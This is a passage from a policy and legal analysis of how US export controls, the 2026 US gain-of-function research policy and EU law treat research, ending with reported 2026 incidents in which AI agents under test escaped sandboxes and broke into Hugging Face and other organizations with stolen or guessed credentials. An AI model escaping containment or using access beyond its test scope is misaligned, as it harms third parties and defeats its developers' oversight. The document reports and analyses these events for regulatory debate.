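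Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers who regained access to Fable 5 in July therefore got a somewhat more restricted model than the one they had lost in June.

### Trusted partners and the first release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a step. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to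 other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in this section of the order authorized a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

The stated purpose of choosing partners is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organizations that should get help with access. Its instructions to agencies mention researchers only once, as people with whom officials may share their test results.

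Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

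Accounts differ on who picked OpenAI's first partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and The Decoder relayed a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Most likely, OpenAI proposed names and the government could refuse them. For Mythos 5, Lutnick plainly made the final decision, whoever first drafted the annex. Axios calls all of OpenAI's first partners companies, so universities seem to have been left out of that release too. OpenAI objected to the arrangement in its announcement, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

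The broad launch went ahead after July 8. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had cleared it, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the text of the executive order. But later that month Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening would already have known this.

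Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only and warns that an administration could secretly favor its allies when choosing who gets early access. The think tank and Anthropic both accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic wants a statute with a transparent process. On August 3, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) asked the administration for its criteria and appeal process, and whether it meant to use export controls again on foreign nationals in the United States. They argued that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, which are cheap and which the U.S. government cannot switch off.

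The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still withholding it. Mayer Brown had suggested that the bureau use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that worry it, so that every developer could see them. The bureau's November rule on chips did not do this. A university that wants early access to a covered model therefore cannot look up whether research would qualify it as a trusted partner, or whom to ask.

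## US oversight of gain-of-function research

About three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the White House approved a policy on dangerous biology. The policy sorts research differently from those controls, by what an experiment might produce and whether the government is paying for it. For work inside the United States, a scientist's nationality and employer hardly matter. The policy also has a clause on in silico research, meaning research done wholly by computer, which includes much of what biologists do with AI models.

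Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria to produce human insulin. The dispute is over experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Virologists have done these experiments to learn which wild strains might start a pandemic and to design vaccines in advance. Critics fear that an accident or theft could start a pandemic.

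### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

The argument over gain-of-function research became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers voluntarily stopped work on the virus until early 2013. Under a 2012 policy, federal agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, a 2014 policy required any organization with federal life-sciences funding to review its own work on those agents and toxins, whoever paid for it. Guidance in 2017 added a separate review for projects that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined these rules and extended them to more experiments. In an interview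 with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects.

On May 5, 2025, the day before institutions had to start complying with the 2024 policy, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. In June, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other such projects until the new policy was in place. The order had given officials 120 days to write that policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took more than 14 months.

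### Seven outcomes and a question of likelihood

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all four earlier policies and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. An experiment has to meet two conditions to count as DGOF research. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

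- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- disrupting a protective immune response to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
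- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harm from the spread of knowledge, called an information hazard, can also count.

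Without this condition, the ban would cover much routine biology. Microbiologists often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, and drug resistance is the third outcome on the list. Whether a federal agency can fund the experiment depends on how much damage those bacteria could do outside the laboratory.

Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have equally serious consequences. An agency may fund it once outside reviewers have checked that it isn't DGOF research. The categories differ mainly in how likely the outcome is. If specialists would call an outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the project is in neither category. If they would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", the project needs review. If the risk is substantial, or the scientists are trying to produce the outcome, the ban applies.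 These terms have no numerical definitions, so two reasonable reviewers could disagree about an experiment with a one-in-twenty chance of producing a more transmissible virus.

### From the investigator's signature to the outside panel

The principal investigator is the first to decide whether her project meets either definition, and she must attest to her answer in writing before applying for federal money. Her institution attests that her answer is correct, and a designated official there certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

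If a researcher thinks her project may be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research, she must involve her institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with life-science expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before she applies for funding. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which sets out safeguards and any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming DGOF research. The agency sends both documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The agency makes its decision after receiving the panel's recommendation, which should come within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited case such as a public health emergency.

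The panel is less independent than its name suggests, because federal agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Members' expertise ranges from microbiology to law enforcement and national security. However, the panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations. This partly addresses a complaint in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which urged the Department of Health and Human Services to tell the public more about how it assesses such work.

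If the investigator signs a negative attestation, stating that her project is in neither category, the project does not go to the committee or the panel. The funding agency still checks the attestation if the proposal is a serious candidate for funding, and the panel may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

An investigator who knowingly signs a false attestation can lose her current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and her institution risks the same penalties. Anyone who fails to notice and report within 24 hours that a project has unexpectedly become DGOF research also risks them. Funding recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what it lost to a false claim.

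These penalties have to be severe because the procedure relies on scientists to report themselves. An investigator who honestly answers yes faces months of paperwork and may lose the project, and she can avoid both by falsely answering no, as long as nobody checks.

### Who has to comply

The U.S. Government's policy defines a "research institution" as any legal entity that conducts life-sciences research, including corporations, partnerships and sole proprietorships as well as universities. A drug company's chemist cannot get one of Anthropic's discounted seats for scientists, but would go through the same steps as a professor if both applied for the same federal grant, whether or not either hoped to earn money from the results.

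An intention to publish doesn't exempt research from this oversight either, although it is the main reason research falls outside the export regulations. Publication can even count against a project, because knowledge that helps someone cause harm is treated as a consequence of the research. A risk mitigation plan may therefore include limits on sharing information. A lab that accepts such limits might lose the fundamental research exclusion for its results and have to comply with export law as well.

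An institution's obligations depend on its federal funding. If the government pays for a project, the whole procedure applies. If a foundation or company pays for a project at a university that receives other federal life-sciences funds, the university must identify any dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research and report it once a year, but it is only "strongly encouraged" to have procedures for stopping DGOF research. An institution with no federal funds is encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that not doing so may affect its future eligibility for federal grants and contracts.

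That warning will worry a start-up that hopes for a government contract, but it means little to a company that relies on private investment. Such a company could make a virus more transmissible without violating this policy. The White House concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research in the country would require a new statute. An interagency working group is to consider how to manage the risks of privately funded work.

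### Designing an agent and building it

The in silico clause exempts purely computational projects from the ban, even those that design new pathogens, unless an entity of concern is involved. Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern conducts it outside the United States. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, even if the design came from a computer.

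A virology lab at a state university might have an NIH grant and want to know whether a certain bird virus could adapt to mammals. In its first project, the lab uses an AI model to redesign the virus's surface protein and rank the variants by how well they should attach to mammalian cells. Nobody handles a virus, and the clause allows the work, but the investigator still has to evaluate the project and sign an attestation because bioinformatics counts as life-sciences research. If a partner institute in a country of concern ran part of the analysis, the government could not fund the work. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in the lab itself would not cause that problem, since the restriction on individuals applies only to research abroad. Her nationality could still matter within the lab under the deemed-export rule.

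The lab then wants to build the most promising variants and see whether they infect cells. This could change the virus's host range, the fifth outcome on the list, so the investigator can no longer simply sign "no". She and the review committee write an assessment for the government panel. If the panel concludes that the experiment is DGOF research, no federal agency can fund it. The lab may instead change the plan, for instance by attaching the redesigned proteins to harmless particles that cannot reproduce, to test whether the proteins stick to mammalian cells without creating a virus that can spread.

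If the lab proposes both stages together, the plan to build the variants triggers the policy's full review from the start. If it applies for the design work alone, it can finish and publish the designs before any outside reviewer has considered how they might be used. A company with no federal funding could then build one of the variants, and this policy would not require it to tell anyone.

There is still a good case for restricting the construction of dangerous viruses but not their design. A computer file can't infect anyone, and turning it into a working virus takes skill, equipment and usually DNA from a commercial supplier. Banning the design of dangerous variants would also slow people who need to predict them, including vaccine developers. But the argument gets weaker as the skill becomes easier to obtain. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring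 AI dangers* (2026) describes an open letter of June 2026 in which technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. They asked Congress to make suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep records of them. This screening would also apply to privately funded companies, before they could turn a design into an organism.

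The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI. Developers still largely decide, through their own vetted-access programs, which biologists may get a model's help with a dangerous design.

### Vetting people and laboratories

The July policy leaves in force an older system that regulates laboratories and the people who work in them. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, covers roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to keep any of them must register and accept inspections. Everyone with access needs approval after an FBI security risk assessment, which searches government databases for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism.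 These legal requirements carry criminal penalties and apply whether funding is public or private.

Each system covers some work that the other misses. A privately funded company that the July policy doesn't cover still has to register with the Select Agent Program if it works with Ebola. But that program depends on a list, and a newly designed virus with no listed relative may not be on it. The July policy has no list of pathogens, so it would cover the new virus if a federal grant paid for the work.

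Checking people also has limits, and the best-known example is the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In 2008 the FBI named the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had a security clearance, and his work gave him a good reason to handle the bacteria. He had also helped the FBI analyze the evidence. He died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

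Congress introduced the FBI's checks on individuals after the attacks, so Ivins had not passed one when the letters went out. A check probably would not have stopped him, because it searches databases for convictions and other official records, and he kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began. In 2011, a panel led by a psychiatrist concluded that his medical history contained enough to disqualify him from a clearance, had anyone followed it up. Laboratories must now assess whether staff who work with the most dangerous agents are suitable, and continue to monitor them. This is much more intrusive than checking an identity card or a university post, and it still depends on colleagues noticing warning signs.

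All this assumes the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the letters. Its scientific case relied on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask he kept. The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science, and their committee reported in 2011 that the evidence was consistent with a link to the flask but could not establish the spores' origin on its own. The committee also found that the Justice Department had overstated the strength of the genetic evidence. It did not judge Ivins's guilt, for which investigators had other, circumstantial evidence. It accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain, which was held mostly by research laboratories, so the material very likely came from a legitimate lab at some point, even if someone else mailed it.

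A signed attestation would be no better protection against such a person. Someone who plans to misuse a pathogen can apply for a grant to do respectable work and leave their other plans out of the application.

### The dispute over vague definitions

Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 policy, was less sure about its replacement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the new policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight in principle, but complained that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would "impede our ability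 as a nation" to respond to outbreaks.

The text partly supports them. It describes DGOF research as work that should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says to weigh the benefits for medical treatments against the harm. An agency may fund potential DGOF research after review, yet the risk mitigation plan reviewers need is "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded work has DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-sciences funding. Under the broader requirement, a one-person biotech company could have to find five independent experts.

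Tuberculosis research shows the effect of a broad definition. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Scientists objected that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody studies that were not directly connected with a pathogen. Most of this work seems unlikely to start a pandemic.

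Critics also say the ban will leave the country less prepared. Allen Segal, the microbiology society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that scientists must keep studying the most threatening pathogens. The new policy still lets scientists study such pathogens but bars them from using federal money to make them more dangerous. The critics would be more persuasive if they named vaccines or treatments that came from such experiments and could not have come from safer ones.

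The administration replies that it has simplified the rules and kept useful medicine out of the ban. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), describes the result as "a single, clear standard" and says that officials do not intend to impede basic or applied research. The policy itself says that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) welcomed the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives.

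The contradictions in the text make the claim of clarity hard to accept. The assurance about medicine is more useful, but it does not settle the difficult cases. A team testing whether a vaccine will protect against next year's virus may need to make a variant that escapes the vaccine, which is the second outcome on the list. Reviewers weigh the experiment's medical purpose as a benefit, but that purpose does not exempt it from review.

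A broad definition has an advantage over a list of pathogens because it can cover an organism nobody has thought of yet. How well it works will depend on the guidance and the people who apply it.

### The review body and the list of entities

Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Officials also had until November 17 to produce a list of entities of concern. By early December there was no public sign that any of these deadlines had been met. The list may exist unpublished, because officials have to publish it only "as appropriate". A working review body would be easier to notice, because ASPR promised it would be "public-facing".

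The delay keeps existing projects on hold. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potential DGOF research would remain paused until its own requirements were ready. Agencies can process them only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. An investigator who honestly reports a borderline experiment therefore has to wait for a panel that may not exist, while one who signs a negative attestation can continue. The computational lab has a similar but smaller problem, because without a published list it cannot be sure whether a foreign co-author would turn permitted design work into prohibited research.

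## Research exemptions in European Union law

European Union law has no general definition of a bona fide researcher. Three EU laws give research special treatment, and each uses a different test. Eligibility under the 2019 copyright directive depends on the organization. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, it depends on the organization, the person and the project. The AI Act's exemption depends only on the activity, so a company's research team can be exempt from that act without qualifying for the privileges in the other two laws.

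### Copying works for research

Building an AI model usually begins with copying huge amounts of mostly copyrighted text and images. EU Directive 2019/790 permits copying for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to find things like patterns and correlations. One article of the directive covers researchers, and another covers everyone.

Article 3 lets research organizations, along with libraries, museums and archives, mine anything to which they have lawful access, as long as they do it for scientific research. They may keep the copies, stored securely, so that others can verify their results. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids this mining is unenforceable.

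Article 4 covers anyone mining for any purpose, including profit. The practical difference for a commercial developer is that a copyright owner, such as a publisher, can refuse by reserving the right to mine. For material on the open web, the owner must do this in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. The miner may keep copies only as long as the mining requires.

Article 2 defines a research organization as a university, a research institute or any other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The entity must also operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. A drug company that pays dividends therefore does not qualify, even if its scientists do good research.

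The definition also excludes an entity if a company has decisive influence over it and enjoys preferential access to its results. A company can therefore fund, and perhaps even control, a laboratory without disqualifying it, as long as the company sees the findings no earlier than anyone else. It can also buy early access to the findings of a university that it doesn't control. The directive's preamble is a little stricter, since it excludes organizations where a company's control, for instance as a shareholder, "could result in" preferential access. The preamble also accepts partnerships with business and lets researchers use a private partner's tools for the mining.

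### Kneschke v LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke brought the case that tested this definition for AI. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, had published LAION-5B, a free dataset of almost six billion entries, each pairing a link to an online image with a description of it. To build it, LAION's software downloaded the images and checked whether the descriptions matched. One of the images was Kneschke's. It came from a photo agency whose website terms banned automated downloading, and he sued LAION for copying it.

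LAION had close ties to industry. Stability AI helped pay for the dataset and then used part of it to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose weights leaked in 2022. Kneschke also pointed out that some of LAION's members were employed by AI companies.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that compiling a dataset can be scientific research, even though it produces no new knowledge by itself, because it is a basis for later discoveries. The court considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. It treated companies' use of the dataset as irrelevant, and remarked that research by companies is still research. Kneschke also had not shown that Stability AI had decisive influence over LAION or got preferential access to its work.

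Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception. It also held that LAION could rely on the general exception, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could recognize a reservation written in ordinary prose in a website's terms. On that second ground, a business that made the same copy would also have won. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

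An organization can easily satisfy the rule on preferential access by making its results available to everyone. A company that wants a dataset can help a non-profit build one, then download it when everyone else can. Andy Baio, a technologist and writer, called this "data laundering" in 2022.

The accusation is partly fair. LAION-5B contained links to images, not the images, so Stability AI had to make its own copies and needed its own legal justification for them. LAION's research exception covered only its own copying. But Stability AI did benefit from LAION's expensive work of finding and filtering the images. Publishing the dataset for free also helped people with no connection to Stability AI, including academics who wanted to examine what image generators learn from. The makers of closed datasets rarely allow this.

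Neither Hamburg ruling settles what a developer may do when it trains a model. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that the mining exceptions did not cover song lyrics a model had memorized.

### Cambridge Analytica

Researchers need only the legal right to copy a photograph on the open web, but to use the records that a social network keeps about its users, they also need the company to give them access. People who argue against such access usually cite Cambridge Analytica.

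In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook through his private company. The quiz was billed as a research app used by psychologists, and about 270,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps also collect data on users' friends, and the company later estimated that the app might have reached up to 87 million people, few of whom had seen the quiz. Kogan passed data to SCL, the parent group of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns. According to *The New York Times*, Cambridge Analytica paid more than $800,000 of the cost and let him keep a copy of the data for his own research.

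Facebook found out from a *Guardian* article in December 2015. It removed the app and asked the parties to certify that they had deleted the data, but told the affected users nothing until newspapers covered the story again in March 2018. Facebook maintained that Kogan had lied about the purpose of the app. Kogan replied that for well over a year the app's terms had openly allowed him to sell the data, and that nobody at Facebook had objected.

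The Kogan case is an imperfect example of research access turned to commercial use, though it has become the standard one. Facebook's rules at the time let any developer collect data on users' friends, so Kogan's app did not need his academic status to get it. His university post made the app look harmless to the people who installed it, and probably to Facebook. The failure was mostly that Facebook handed out personal data without checking anyone and had no means of getting it back.

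The effect on elections is also doubtful. The UK's data protection regulator examined Cambridge Analytica's systems and reported in 2020 that its methods were largely well known and that the company's own staff had doubts about the accuracy of its predictions. The breach of users' privacy was real regardless of any effect on votes.

Facebook cut back the data available through its programming interfaces in 2018, which ended a good deal of work by honest researchers. In 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as a reason. An official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not require this and left room for good-faith research in the public interest. A platform with something to hide has a motive to be strict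 about privacy when a critic asks for data, so there is a case for letting someone other than the platform decide who gets access.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" data that the public can't see. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks in the Union, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and whether a platform's own countermeasures work.

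Applicants have to show that they:

- belong to a research organization, as the copyright directive defines it;
- are independent from commercial interests;
- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential, and have described how;
- need the data they are asking for, and for that length of time;
- will use it only for research on those systemic risks or the measures against them;
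- will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The first condition adopts copyright law's full definition of a research organization, including the rule on decisive influence, and the second is stricter. LAION could have industry sponsors and members with industry jobs and still count as a research organization, but a team with the same connections might well fail to show that it was independent from commercial interests, a phrase the Act does not define. The preamble widens the first condition to include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

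Article 40, unlike US export law, requires researchers to publish their results in return for the data. A team that promises to publish must still meet all the other conditions.

Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether a researcher qualifies and sends the platform a binding request for data. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the platform's home regulator makes the final decision. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator can withdraw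 a researcher's status if an investigation shows that she no longer meets the conditions.

Kogan would have passed the first test because he worked at a real university. If he had answered honestly about his funding, he would have disclosed a political consultancy and failed on independence. If he had lied, the data security condition would have been the last defense. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they analyze the data on a controlled system and take away only their findings. Like Shevlane's proposal for uploaded analysis tools, this protects against dishonest researchers better than any signed form does.

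None of this worked in practice until the European Commission's detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, more than three years after the Act became law. The rules set up a common application portal, require platforms to publish an inventory of their data, and provide for mediation when a platform and a regulator disagree. The process is slow for anyone who wants to study an election while it is happening. The home regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, so a team that applied on the first day might not have heard until late February 2026, and it still had to obtain the data after that.

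Article 40 has a faster route for data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers need neither a university affiliation nor a regulator's approval, though they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. The platform therefore judges the applications itself, and the results have been poor. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made the procedure so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. Among other things, the Commission objected to terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting such data independently. The fine suggests that it was right to have a regulator decide applications for non-public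 data, even though that route involves a long wait.

### Two exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes duties on people who make or use AI, but it does not give researchers any access rights. Article 2 contains two exemptions from these duties for research, and they work differently.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts any AI system or model that its developer makes and supplies only for scientific research and development. The exemption applies to the system or model rather than to the people who use it, and lasts only while research remains its sole purpose. A protein model that a drug company builds for its own experiments could qualify, since the article does not mention universities or profit. A chatbot made for general sale does not qualify, even if a professor uses it in her research. The preamble,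 reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, confirms that any other AI system people may use for research remains subject to the Act.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before its developer has placed it on the market or put it into service. The exemption applies even when the purpose is commercial. If OpenAI builds a product purely to make money, its development work is exempt until release. The only exception is "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on it. Trying out a medical chatbot on patients would be an example.

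Neither exemption requires publication, independence or a public mission, and developers don't have to apply or get approval. A developer decides for itself that it is exempt and learns that it was wrong only if a regulator disagrees. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the site HealthManagement, warns that the exemptions depend on often blurred boundaries between the laboratory and the real world and between scientific and commercial aims, which leaves room for misuse.

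There is a reasonable argument for such a loose test, but it depends on an assumption that stopped holding in the summer of 2026. The AI Act is a product safety law, and the assumption was that a model could not hurt anybody outside the laboratory if nobody outside could use it. If that were true, it would make no difference whether the laboratory belonged to a university or a company.

### Agents that left their test environments

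On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, which OpenAI had been evaluating internally. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, the models got out of a sealed test environment and combined previously unknown software flaws with stolen passwords.

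Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of its test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Companies test how dangerous a model is before they sell it, and outside safety testers do similar work. Both clearly count as research, testing or development. The dispute is over whether they still count after the agent being tested has broken into somebody else's servers.

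Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. He concedes that the law's drafters never foresaw agents escaping during a test, but calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service because the agent got out. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, likewise concludes that Article 2(8) probably keeps the episode outside the Act's incident-reporting rules.

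The Act's wording supports their position on the unreleased model. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use, which a developer does on purpose. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either. OpenAI was not trying to gather data on how its agents performed against Hugging Face, so it was not testing them in real-world conditions as the Act defines it.

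A Commission official gave Euronews the opposite reading, on condition of anonymity. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

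The comparison works better as a policy argument than as a reading of the law. Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market, which is different from affecting a market. The official's reading would also make the exemption depend on how well the test environment contains the model. If two laboratories ran the same test with the same precautions and one environment failed by chance, only that laboratory's test would count as regulated from the start. That may be a good incentive to build better test environments, but the legislators did not include this condition in the law.

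Other arguments for applying the Act do not rely on the escape at all.

The simplest route to enforcement seems to be through the released model, at least for its part in the incident. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-5.6 in late June. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market when the evaluation ran, OpenAI was no longer testing it "prior to" its release, and Article 2(8) does not cover it. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic if the Claude model in its tests was already on sale. But the unreleased model seems to have done more of the damage. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

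Another question is whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they have not released it externally. Apollo Research, which studies deception and related risks in AI systems, argues in detail that the Act can begin to apply once a developer releases a system internally. The Commission's guidelines give this some support. As Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider* explains, a model that a company uses only internally is generally out of scope, unless it is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. A research model that helps to write the code for a product on sale might be essential in this sense. Someone would have to show that OpenAI's model was used in this way and not only studied in experiments. If it was, OpenAI could hardly rely on Article 2(6), since scientific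 research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

The broadest argument rests on the Act's extra duties for providers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. It had taken the same view by August 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), so it did not invent the position for this case. But Article 2(8) exempts the kind of development that makes up the first part of that lifecycle. The two can be reconciled if the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market, but then also cover their earlier development. On that reading, a developer could avoid the duties by never releasing the model, however dangerous it was in the laboratory. The Commission's statement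 is also hard to reconcile with its official's promise not to enforce during testing.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, could use its powers on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, believes that the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and staff. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident.

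OpenAI did not submit a report after an earlier episode in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. If so, the Commission already treats at least some accidents during testing as reportable, regardless of the research exemption.

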